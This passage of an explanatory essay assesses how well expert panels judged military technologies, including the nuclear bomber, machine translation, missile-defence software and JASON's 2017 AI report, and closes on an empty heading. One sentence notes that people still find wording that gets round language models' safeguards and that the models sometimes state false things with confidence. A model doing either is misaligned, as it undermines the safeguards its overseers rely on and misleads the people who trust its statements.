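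Panels reviewed the programme repeatedly, as Congress's auditors at GAO recorded:

| Date | Reviewers | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | Air Force Scientific Advisory Board committee | Cut the programme by half |
| March 1955 | Pentagon technical group, partly after a two-day visit | Useful military flight looks more probable |
| June 1955 | Air Force Scientific Advisory Board committee | Mostly attainable, but perhaps three to five years late |
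| May and June 1957 | Two Air Force panels | Present technology cannot meet the requirement for a supersonic bomber |
| February 1958 | Pentagon panel | Do not speed up the programme for an early flight |
| June 1959 | General Advisory Committee | Prepare for flight tests if the Pentagon wants this system |

The last entry comes from the committee that had reviewed the hydrogen bomb ten years earlier. It thought developers would probably produce reactor fuel that made the engine good enough for military aircraft. A month later, the Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, disagreed. He said the programme had spent most of $900 million looking for short cuts to an early flight and was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

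By then the Idaho site had a new $8 million hangar for an aircraft weighing at least 600,000 pounds. The Atomic Energy Commission had already ruled out flying such an aircraft from there because of the danger to the public, and the hangar never housed one.

President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961. It had cost $1,040 million, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. In a statement partly quoted in AOPA's *The airplane that never was*, Kennedy said that after nearly 15 years of work, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

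### Did the Lexington group get it wrong?

Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) concludes that the sceptical physicists were right. They were certainly right to doubt the Air Force's five-year timetable, but the Lexington group had rejected it too. The group's estimate of fifteen years from 1948 pointed to 1963, the earliest date that York thought possible for even a marginal aircraft. The group also estimated that the project would cost at least a billion dollars, and the government spent that much without achieving a nuclear-powered flight. By 1963 the United States also had hundreds of long-range missiles, as the group had warned it might.

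Under the scoring rule, the group was right that a reactor could power a jet engine and right to doubt the bomber's usefulness. Its judgment that some version could fly remains open because nobody finished one. The Air Force's prediction counts as a wrong endorsement because its timing was wrong, and its supporters used the review selectively to defend the project.

The group still deserves some of the blame for how people used its verdict. "Some version of nuclear-powered flight" could mean an aircraft that barely left the ground, and supporters could blame any failure on a lack of "adequate resources." If the group had stated how light the shield had to be for the bomber to outperform an ordinary one, its verdict would have been much harder to misuse.

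### What separated the successes from the failure?

Reviewers made most of their successful endorsements without a measurement that settled the matter. MAUD knew the critical mass only roughly, the General Advisory Committee said no experiment could replace a full test, and von Neumann's panel calculated its warhead weights before the most relevant test. The nuclear bomber's developers, by contrast, had plenty of measurements, many of them discouraging.

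The bigger difference was the margin for error. If MAUD had overestimated the atomic bomb's power by a factor of 100, the bomb would still have equalled 18 tons of TNT, while bombers in 1941 could carry only a few tons of explosives. The hydrogen bomb was expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic one, so it could fall well short and still be a formidable weapon. A missile with a hydrogen warhead could miss its target by miles and still destroy it. These margins also made up for large cost overruns.

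The nuclear bomber had no such margin. Every extra ton of shielding reduced its speed or its load, while ordinary bombers kept improving. In 1959 the Pentagon's evaluators concluded that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over ordinary ones. The beam weapons that the Fletcher panel encouraged also lacked a margin, since they fell far short of the minimum performance they needed.

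A plan to test the weakest part of a project also helped, though less consistently. MAUD advised testing a 20-stage model of its uranium separation plant before spending large sums. But by late 1942 the Americans intended to start on a plant of about 4,600 stages before finishing a ten-stage trial version. They then had serious trouble with the fine barriers that separate the uranium, and had to use another method for the final stage of enrichment. For the hydrogen bomb, the committee listed a test of whether an atomic bomb could ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. A test in May 1951 showed that it could.

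The aircraft programme tested reactors, but it also spent heavily on things it would need only if the reactors succeeded. York complained that only a very small part of the money had gone into a high-performance reactor. The auditors found about $17 million of facilities that the programme had used little or not at all for their intended purpose. In the 1940s, Oppenheimer and his colleagues had recommended showing that a reactor worked before spending heavily on the rest, and several review panels repeated this advice in the 1950s.

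These are four famous cases, so they can't show how often endorsements with a large margin succeed. A margin is also easier to recognise in hindsight. Still, a reviewer in 1948 could have asked how far the shield might exceed its planned weight before the bomber became pointless.

### How much did money matter?

An endorsement can help make itself true by attracting money. The wartime bomb project cost about $2 billion, roughly 100 times MAUD's estimate for its plant, and that money funded several ways of producing bomb material at once. When one was late, another could make up for it. The missile programme also grew and came to develop more than one missile. The Air Force had paid Convair $500,000 for the first six-month study of Atlas. Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the effort the largest American military development ever undertaken in peacetime. Gardner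 defended the cost of developing a second missile alongside Atlas as insurance against failure.

The same verdicts might well have looked too optimistic if the projects had been given less money. The MAUD report's date for the first bomb was too early even with almost unlimited wartime support. Judging reviewers only by the outcome therefore gives them credit for decisions that politicians and managers made later.

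Supporters of the nuclear bomber could argue that it never got the same chance. The programme had eight successive objectives in nine years, and its funding rose and fell with them. A false report in December 1958 that the Soviet Union was flying a nuclear bomber kept the programme funded for a few more years, according to Aviation Week's *False Starts For Aviation's 'Atomic Age'*.

But the programme also failed when it had strong support. From late 1954 to the end of 1956, the Air Force treated a supersonic nuclear-powered bomber as urgent, and construction was well funded. The government cancelled that version partly because the available materials could not withstand the required conditions, which raised the bomber's predicted weight and reduced its supersonic range. The budget was also under pressure, but more money would not have solved the materials problem by the planned date of 1963.

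The hydrogen bomb shows how much the way we score a reviewer's verdict can depend on what a government decides. The General Advisory Committee's five-year estimate assumed a concerted effort, which its members opposed. If Truman had followed their advice, the United States would not have made that effort, and the estimate would probably still be untested.

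## How well did panels judge military computing and early AI?

Panels that reviewed software were usually right about what the programs of their day could not do, but less reliable about how those programs would improve. In 1966 a committee correctly found that machine translation did not work for ordinary scientific texts, but many readers concluded that it never would. In 1985 computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone could trust the software for a missile defence, and nobody built the system that could have settled the question. In 2017 JASON gave the Pentagon a sound account of how neural networks fail, but was too hopeful about self-driving cars and did not foresee the route that led to general-purpose AI.

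### No formula for the requirement

The physicists who reviewed beam weapons in 1987 could calculate that an excimer laser needed about 100 megajoules, because they could estimate how much energy destroys a missile. Reviewers of a program that translates Russian can measure how far its translations fall short, but they have no law for calculating how much data, computing power or ingenuity would close the gap.

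Physics can't rule out such a program either. *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 note on missile-defence software in the files of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", says "there is no law of computer science" that stops people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true. Although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, people can still prove things about a particular program. A reviewer who thinks some software is impossible therefore has to argue mostly from experience of how people write programs and find mistakes, and that experience can go out of date.

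### Machine translation in 1966

By the early 1960s, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding research on machine translation for about a decade, mainly to read Soviet science. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in 1964 it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that two committee members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

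ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning a text into useful English by algorithm, with no human translator or editor. It found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text this way and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". It printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system translated guinea pigs, which Russians call sea piglets, as "the maritime piglets", and another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

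The committee also had measurements. The American Institutes for Research, which later evaluated psychic spying for the CIA, had tested how well people read Russian documents in machine and human translations:

| Compared with a human translation | Physics, unedited | Physics, edited | Earth sciences, unedited | Earth sciences, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower | 16% lower | 5% lower |
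| Reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower | 25% lower | 23% lower |

Human editing improved the machine's translations but removed most of the saving. Machine translation with editing cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for contractors. A government service that used part-time translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English usually needs more words than Russian, but even 30% more would raise that price only to about $21 per 1,000 Russian words. The $36 also excluded overheads and equipment costs. An average document took the Air Force 109 days, while the part-time service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

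Unedited machine translation was cheaper to produce than human translation but slower to read. According to Hutchins, the committee assumed that reading it would take twice as long, and calculated that human translation was therefore cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government's employment office in Washington, and the part-time service used only about 300 of its 4,000 translators in an average month.

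Hutchins thinks it was unfair to compare the four samples with the smoother output of a 1954 demonstration, because two of the four systems were still prototypes and all of them had to process unprepared text, while the demonstration handled only a restricted set of sentences. But the committee's main conclusion from the comparison was that the demonstration had been "deceptively encouraging", which was correct. Hutchins's objection would be serious if the committee had used the comparison to show that the field was going backwards.

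### What became of machine translation

ALPAC still wanted the government to support the study of language with computers as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The Academy forwarded his suggestion in a covering letter because people feared that the report, read alone, might end that research too.

Substantial US government funding for machine translation ended, for about 20 years according to Hutchins. However, several projects had stopped before the committee reported, and a few continued into the 1970s. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins recalls that interest in machine translation became almost shameful.

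Peter Toma, whose company had produced one of ALPAC's four samples, later developed Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Its output still needed editors or patient readers. The larger change came around 1990, when IBM researchers stopped writing grammar rules and had a computer work out how words matched in a huge collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French. Google put a free statistical translator on the web in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. As of late 2026, general-purpose language models can translate a scientific article well enough for most readers to use it without an editor, which meets ALPAC's definition of machine translation.

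ALPAC's near-term verdict was therefore right on both engineering and timing. It also correctly judged a sudden or quick success "very unlikely". It did not claim that machine translation would never work, so it cannot be graded on the long term. The committee printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, and thought it would then be economical because computers were advancing so fast. He was right on both points. Some readers wrongly dismissed the whole idea of machine translation because they took ALPAC's verdict to apply to more than the situation in 1966.

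ALPAC correctly judged how useful machine translation was for the government's need for translations from Russian, which it had been asked to advise on. But it missed a much larger use. Some officials had cited heavy demand for a programme of free translations as evidence of a shortage, and ALPAC rejected their argument because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Google's translator later met that kind of demand.

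It is hard to say how much the lost funding mattered. More money would probably not have produced IBM's method decades earlier, because the method needed large collections of translated text in digital form and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966.

### Could anyone trust the software for a missile defence?

The Strategic Defense Initiative needed software to follow thousands of missiles, warheads and decoys and to assign weapons to them. In 1985 the programme office set up a panel on the problem. One member, David Parnas, had worked on the flight software of a Navy attack aircraft. He resigned in June and published eight essays explaining why he thought the missile-defence software would never be trustworthy.

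In most engineering, a small change in the load on a structure causes a small change in how it behaves, so a few tests cover many cases. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that this isn't true of software. One unusual combination of conditions can make a program fail completely. Testing every combination is impractical. A program that depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

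Programmers release software with errors in it and correct them as users find them. Parnas argued that a missile defence could not improve this way. Its designers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which of their own satellites would survive the first minutes of an attack. They could not rehearse a nuclear attack realistically, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. He wrote that he could not build such a system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this.

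He told The New York Times (1985) that he had reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting. That was quick, but he meant his argument to cover every design, and it did not depend on the details of any one.

The remaining members, known as the Eastport Study Group, thought it did not. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), they accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole system short of a war. They also agreed with Parnas that neither AI nor mathematical proofs of correctness would solve the problem alone. They judged the contractors' designs infeasible because the contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software to be added later, for less than 5% of the cost. But they concluded that suitable software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", if the designers chose a looser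 architecture.

Under this plan, small clusters of satellites would choose their own targets, without a central computer to keep two weapons from firing at the same missile. The group's preliminary simulations suggested that this would take only about 20% more shots during the boost phase. In return, engineers could test one cluster and infer how the rest would behave, much as the Air Force test-fires a few missiles to infer the reliability of the rest.

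The inference works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose 50 groups each have an 80% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 30 work is about 1 in 3,000. But if they all run the same program, an unexpected decoy that confuses it would make them all fail together, and the chance of that could be 20%.

The Eastport group suggested using different software suppliers, so that one supplier's errors would be unlikely to appear in another's programs. A year later, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written for the same missile-defence problem. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The Eastport group also wanted to keep some coordination while the warheads coasted through space, and admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulations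 to test it.

Parnas and the panel also had different goals in mind. Parnas was judging whether the system could achieve Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons useless, which requires very high confidence. The panel thought the first version would do its job if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Software that works four times out of five is far too unreliable for Reagan's aim but might be good enough to create that doubt, so both could have been right.

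The panel's judgement was never tested, because nobody built the system. Brilliant Pebbles was close to the panel's idea, since each satellite could act alone, but the government cancelled it in 1993. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had also named dependable software as one of the main difficulties of an advanced missile defence.

Smaller missile defences provide some evidence. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile because a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown over about 100 hours of running. The missile killed 28 American soldiers, and the corrected software arrived the next day. Israel's Iron Dome has faced many rocket attacks since 2011, and its engineers have been able to improve it between attacks. Both cases support Parnas's view that military software becomes reliable through use. Iron Dome also shows that an imperfect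 defence can be worth having. Neither case tests a system that must work the first time against thousands of nuclear warheads, so both verdicts remain open.

### JASON's report on AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain recent progress in AI and assess whether it was leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can perform any task a human might do. The briefings JASON received were unclassified and came largely from academics.

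JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) focuses on deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. JASON called deep learning's effect on AI "nothing short of revolutionary", but thought the networks were weak on reliability and hard to check. It saw no sign of a similar revolution in AGI and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI spending modest.

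| JASON's claim in January 2017 | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | Companies needed years of further engineering, even where the law was permissive | Wrong endorsement on timing |
| Self-driving military ground vehicles need at least a decade of work | The decade ends in January 2027 | Open |
| Deep networks are unreliable and hard to verify | Developers still can't guarantee how a large model will respond to a new input | Right on engineering |
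| These weaknesses may be part of the networks' nature | Networks make fewer mistakes, but nobody has a general way to rule mistakes out | Open |
| Leading research increasingly needs large organisations with many processors | A few large companies train the strongest models | Right |
| Deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | The most general AI systems all use deep learning | Wrong dismissal on engineering |

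JASON partly contradicted itself on cars. Its summary called self-driving vehicles practical, but its chapter on military uses was much more cautious. That chapter described how recent roadworks, snow, careless children and windblown rubbish bins could confuse a car, and noted that performance was only then becoming acceptable in easy conditions. Later events supported the chapter's caution. Arizona had welcomed self-driving cars since 2015, yet one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there in 2018, and Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

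JASON also overrated one result. It reported that the error rate for captioning images had fallen from 25% to about 3%, below the human rate of 5%. Those figures match results from ImageNet, a contest in which a program gets five guesses at the main object in a photograph, which is much easier than writing a good caption.

JASON's account of reliability has held up better. It described an experiment in which a network correctly identified a picture of a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers added a faint, noise-like pattern, the picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. JASON warned that networks would always have such blind spots. Modern language models have different ones. People still find wording that gets round their safeguards, and the models sometimes state false things with confidence.

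### The general-purpose systems that JASON missed

The Pentagon asked JASON whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence needs, and JASON answered "Generally speaking, no," which was a fair description of the field in 2016. JASON also printed a photograph with an accordion player in it and asked whether another person in the picture would put money in the player's tip bag. No program could discuss that question then, but JASON thought a large enough dataset might make it possible. By 2023, chatbots could discuss such pictures.

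The report even includes a short description of the method that made this possible, which is to train a network by showing it a sentence one word at a time and having it produce the next word. JASON presented this as useful for translation and for answering questions about a sentence. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that made such training practical on a far larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and work on one project for many hours.

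Today's models can't do every task a human can, so they don't meet JASON's strict definition of AGI, though they may meet looser ones. JASON's mistake was to expect deep learning to contribute little to general abilities.

Many experts shared that view. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) records general agreement that human-level AI was many decades away. Readers overstated JASON's verdict, as they had ALPAC's. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017) suggested that sentient machines might be "permanently in the realm of fiction", but JASON's formal findings contain no such prediction.

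### What went wrong?

JASON explained that the main ideas behind neural networks were in place by the 1980s, but took over 20 years to succeed because researchers lacked labelled examples and fast enough processors. It did not consider what another large increase in data and computing power would bring. Forecasters of information technology have often done well by extending the trend in computing power, but in 2017 nobody had a reliable way to predict an AI system's abilities from its computing power. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that used computing power to predict how well a model would guess the next word, though it did not predict what the model would be able to do.

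The more important mistake was to judge the prospects of AGI by the methods then in use. JASON treated AGI as a small, separate field that was not advancing quickly, and it thought deep learning needed large sets of labelled examples except in special cases. Next-word prediction needs no labels, because the text already contains the answer. Sceptics of the V-2 had made a similar mistake when they rejected all rockets because a cordite rocket would be too heavy.

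JASON's view looked sensible because specialised programs had beaten the champions at chess and Go, which people once thought required something like human intelligence. JASON expected further successes to be specialised too. Parnas had noticed in 1985 that once people understand how a program solves a problem, they stop calling the program intelligent. This makes verdicts about AI hard to score unless the reviewers name the tasks in advance.

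The reviewers' caution about reliability was better founded, although a small improvement in reliability at each step can make a large difference over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the first model might dismiss a use that a small improvement would make practical.

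An average success rate is a poor guide to reliability when an opponent can choose the input, as in the panda experiment or a missile attack with new decoys. Errors are less worrying when a person can check the result, as in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, three months after JASON's warning. Maven used neural networks to pick out objects in drone video for human analysts to review.

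## Which review practices went with correct verdicts?

Reviewers who wrongly concluded that a technology couldn't be made to work had usually shown that one design would fail and then rejected every design. Other practices were less consistently associated with correct verdicts. For example, both good and bad reviews compared the required performance with the best demonstrated so far. Independent panels were not clearly more accurate than panels that worked closely with the client.

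### Twenty-one verdicts

The table covers reviews of single technologies, marked as of December 2026. It leaves out promoters, such as Canavan and Teller, and broad surveys, such as STAR21. A dash means the reviewers made no separate claim of that kind.

| Year | Reviewer | Verdict | Outcome | Physics | Engineering | Timing | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | National Academy committee | Gas turbines are too heavy for aircraft | Jets were already flying | – | Wrong dismissal | – | – |
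| 1941 | MAUD Committee | A decisive uranium bomb is possible by the end of 1943 | First bombs in 1945 | Right | Right | Wrong endorsement | Open |
| 1943 | Lord Cherwell | Germany's big rocket is probably a hoax | V-2s hit London in 1944 | – | Wrong dismissal | – | – |
| 1945, 1949 | Vannevar Bush | Atomic missiles that cross oceans are far off and not worth the cost | Atlas on alert in 1959 | – | – | Open | Wrong dismissal |
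| 1948 | Lexington Project | A nuclear aircraft could fly in about 15 years but may be obsolete | Cancelled in 1961 | Right | Open | Open | Right |
| 1949 | General Advisory Committee | Better than even odds of a hydrogen bomb in five years | Tested in 1952 | – | Right | Right | – |
| 1954 | Von Neumann's panel | A long-range missile is possible in six to eight years | Atlas on alert in 1959 | – | Right | Right | Right |
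| 1966 | ALPAC | No useful machine translation of science soon | None for decades | – | Right | Right | Right |
| 1984 | Fletcher's panel | A megawatt visible laser is possible by 1990 | Nobody built one by then | – | – | Wrong endorsement | – |
| 1984 | Ashton Carter | A near-perfect missile defence is too remote to guide policy | No country has one | – | – | – | Right |
| 1985 | David Parnas; Eastport group | Missile-defence software can't be trusted; it can be good enough | Nobody built the system | – | Open (both) | Open (both) | – |
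| 1987 | American Physical Society | Beam weapons are far too weak, and a decision needs a decade or more | Still too weak | – | Right | Right | Open |
| 1988 | National Research Council | Nothing justifies belief in psychic powers | No reliable replication | Right | – | – | – |
| 1998 | Welch's panel | Missile-defence testing is a "rush to failure" | Nine misses in 20 tests | – | Right | – | – |
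| 1999 | JASON | Nobody has shown that X-rays trigger hafnium, and a bomb is not likely within 20 years | Other laboratories found no effect | Right | Open | Open | – |
| 2002 | Institute for Defense Analyses | The hafnium experiment was flawed | Other laboratories found no effect | Right | – | – | – |
| 2003 | American Physical Society | Boost-phase defence is not feasible | Nobody has built one | – | Open | – | – |
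| 2012 | National Research Council | Boost-phase defence is impractical, and the Alaska interceptors are weak | No realistic test | – | Open | – | Open |
| 2017 | JASON | Deep learning is unreliable and will do little for general AI; law limits self-driving cars more than technology does | Still unreliable, but the basis of general AI; cars took years longer | – | Right on reliability, wrong dismissal on general AI | Wrong endorsement | – |
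| 2019 | Defense Science Board | Quantum radar offers the Pentagon nothing new | No public radar beats ordinary ones | – | – | – | Open |
| 2022 | American Physical Society | US defences will stay weak against North Korea for 15 years | Period not over | – | – | – | Open |

All three mistakes about engineering are wrong dismissals, and all three about timing are wrong endorsements. The first pattern arises partly because, when a panel wrongly backs a weapon's engineering, the government usually cancels the programme before anyone can prove that the weapon was unbuildable. The verdict then remains unresolved, as it did for the nuclear bomber.

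### One design or every design?

The 1940 committee had good evidence about industrial turbines, Cherwell about cordite rockets, and JASON in 2017 about specialised neural networks. Each went wrong by applying that evidence to machines that worked differently. ALPAC and the physicists of 1987 also studied existing machines, but ALPAC limited its verdict to the near future, and the physicists said a decision needed more research.

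One reason to expect this kind of mistake is that a panel that dismisses a weapon has to be right about every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas a panel that endorses a weapon needs only one design to work. The General Advisory Committee, for example, was right about the hydrogen bomb even though the design it had discussed failed.

The numbers alone would not be convincing. Nine reviewers have a settled mark for engineering, if JASON's 2017 mark is the one for general AI. Five of the nine judged mainly from existing machines, and all three mistakes are among those five. If the mistakes were spread at random, the chance of that would be

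(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 12%

Testing seven unrelated practices on the same cases would give about a 59% chance (1 − 0.88⁷) of finding at least one pattern that strong by luck. A narrower description, "rejected every design because one would fail", fits all three mistakes and none of the six correct verdicts. The chance of such a match by luck is only 1 in 84, but it is easy to find a description that fits the mistakes once you know which verdicts were wrong.

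The same issue also arises in the argument about the 2003 study of boost-phase defence, whose verdict has not yet been shown right or wrong. Levi (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, objected that much of the delay in the study came from making the defender wait for a fairly precise track of the missile before firing. In the same exchange, Wilkening (2004) calculated that interceptors fired from aircraft should be effective against liquid-fuel missiles. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) replied for the study group that this calculation assumed an airborne radar that did not exist and would take more than ten years to field. Garwin (2004), who had refuted the case for Brilliant Pebbles, thought the study's analysis supported a more favourable verdict on stopping North Korean missiles than its executive summary gave.

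The group had tried to protect its verdict by making most of its assumptions favour the defence. It gave the attacker only early-1960s missile technology and left out countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. If the defence fails even under these assumptions, more realistic ones can only strengthen the verdict. This is a good method, but it works only if every important assumption favours the defence, and Levi complained that the firing delay did not.

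### Measuring the gap

The 1987 physicists and ALPAC both compared what a job required with what anyone had demonstrated, and both were right about the near term. But the 1940 committee made the same kind of comparison and wrongly thought turbines would be about 12 to 14 times too heavy for aircraft.

Comparing a technology's current performance with what a weapon needs gives good evidence about what works today, but to make a forecast, reviewers also need an estimate of how fast the technology is improving. This holds even when the gap is very large. The beam weapons fell short by factors of 20 to a million, and none of them has closed the gap. But fibre lasers improved about 30,000-fold, from about a watt in the late 1980s to 30 kilowatts on a warship in 2014. Von Neumann's panel did estimate the rate of improvement, for the weight of warheads, and got its date right, though that is only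 one case.

### Opponents and replication

Carter is the best and nearly the only example of a reviewer who considered how the opponent would respond and was right. It is too early to tell whether most later reviews that did so were right. But there is good evidence that opponents do respond. The American Physical Society quotes a Pentagon assessment that China's military justifies work on decoys, jamming and manoeuvring warheads as necessary to counter missile defences.

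Considering an opponent's possible countermeasures can also mislead reviewers. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and have to last at least another decade, so planners try to look 20 years ahead and tend to assume the worst. A reviewer who assumes the opponent will have every possible countermeasure will hardly ever endorse a defence.

Demanding replication worked very well for hafnium, but JASON and the Institute for Defense Analyses judged the same experiment, so their reviews count as a single weapons case. The psychic research is a second case, of a different kind. Replication helps only when someone claims to have already seen an effect. Nobody could have replicated an atomic bomb in 1941, and requiring reviewers to wait for a demonstration would have blocked the correct endorsements of the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile.

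### Dates, conditions and second reviews

Four of the settled reviews gave a definite date or period for success. The General Advisory Committee and von Neumann's panel were right, while the MAUD Committee and Fletcher's panel gave dates that were too early. These results give no sign that naming a date makes reviewers more accurate, but it does make their forecasts easier to check than a vague one like Bush's "very long period of time."

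Naming a test that could change the verdict has a better record, though mostly because it helped people who took up the question later. JASON suggested repeating the hafnium experiment with a stronger X-ray source, and another team did so. The Lexington group never specified how light the bomber's shield had to be, so the Air Force could quote its verdict for years.

Repeating a review helped when an important fact had changed. In 1943, within days of seeing a liquid-fuel design, all but one member of a British rocket committee accepted that the German rocket was feasible. Von Neumann's panel reopened the question of long-range missiles after the hydrogen bomb had removed one of Bush's main objections. By contrast, panels reviewed the nuclear bomber at least six times in the 1950s, and the programme continued whatever they advised.

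JASON's work on the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons is a more recent example. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) compares three verdicts. In 2006 JASON found that most types of core had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. After 2010 researchers began to see some effects of ageing, and in 2019 a two-page JASON assessment urged the government to resume making cores "expeditiously". The 2026 study was more reassuring and drew on five more years of experiments. Readers who knew only the 2019 assessment would have been more worried than the later evidence justified.

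### JASON's disputes with the Pentagon

Late in 2001 DARPA, which had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members decided the three did not meet their standards. DARPA cancelled the contract and complained that JASON focused too much on physics and had not adapted to the post-Cold War world, according to *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002). Roy Schwitters, a physicist in the group, called this "nonsense" and said the group had been adding biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Representative Rush Holt told congressional leaders that choosing JASON's members would compromise its objectivity.

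In May 2002 the Pentagon's research and engineering office hired JASON under a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year (*JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*, Physics Today, 2002). DARPA's complaint still deserves some weight, because people who choose their own colleagues may choose people like themselves, and JASON's clearest mistake in the table concerns computing. But nobody can say whether DARPA's three candidates would have made the group better at judging AI.

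Seventeen years later, the research and engineering office also ended the arrangement. On 28 March 2019, the Pentagon cancelled its search for a new contract because the office now needed only one study, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019). The old contract expired three days later. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon said it made "economic sense" to end the programme, which had cost about $35 million over five years.

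The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had JASON studies under way and stepped in that April to keep them going. In December 2019, Congress ordered the Pentagon to restore its old arrangement with JASON and expected the acquisition office to manage the new contract, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that the nuclear agency extended its $5 million contract while the Pentagon worked on this. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) reports that the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million.

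JASON was still working in 2026 through MITRE, the non-profit company that has long managed its contracts. But a client can limit an independent panel without choosing its members or cutting its funding. In July 2026 the nuclear agency answered a request for JASON's unclassified plutonium summary with a copy that had all its text blanked out, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency cited an exemption that covers internal government deliberations. It released the summary's text on 7 August but withheld the full report. In the summary, JASON asks for rigorous external peer review of some of the statistics on ageing, but outsiders can't do that review without the data.

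The Pentagon's advisers have moved further from JASON's model. The board that replaced the Defense Science Board in 2026 soon had 33 members, and the Secretary of War had approved them all. The Department of War says it chose the latest appointees for "their disruptive mindset and commitment to the American warfighter", and wants the board to replace "competing recommendations" with "one voice". But competing recommendations can be valuable. In June 1943, British ministers heard Cherwell, Sandys and Jones disagree about the rocket before deciding to bomb Peenemünde.

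### Were independent panels more accurate?

The record doesn't show that independent reviewers were right more often. The American Physical Society in 1987, ALPAC, and JASON in 1999 were independent of the programmes they reviewed, and were right. The 1940 committee and JASON in 2017 were also independent, but both made wrong dismissals. Von Neumann's panel worked for the Air Force official who wanted the missile, and Welch's panel reported to the office whose programme it criticised, yet both were right. The hafnium reviews come closest to a controlled comparison, and there the independent group and the Pentagon-funded group reached the same verdict.

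Independence probably helps most to keep reviewers from telling a client that a favourite project will work when it won't. Many members of Fletcher's panel came from weapons laboratories or defence contractors, and its forecast for lasers was too optimistic. Independence doesn't help reviewers come up with an idea that the whole field lacks.

A correct review is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The American Physical Society argues that presidential advocacy, political pressure and a sense of urgency launched many missile-defence efforts before anyone had examined them properly. It recommends independent reviews of every approach, followed by action. As evidence it lists Welch's report and three later ones, by JASON in 2010, the Defense Science Board in 2011 and the National Research Council in 2012. The three later reports all dealt with telling warheads from decoys. JASON wanted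 outside scientists to have "full inside knowledge" of the programme and money to run their own simulations, propose alternatives and play the part of the enemy. The society judges that the Pentagon has addressed some of the problems these reports raised but has not solved them.

The list is selective, since all four reviews are critical, and a scientific society naturally favours more reviews by scientists. Agreement between panels can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The Arms Control Association's *Back to the Drawing Board* notes that the 2011 and 2012 panels both doubted boost-phase defence, as the physicists had before them. If all three relied on similar assumptions about firing delays, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

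### What outsiders don't know

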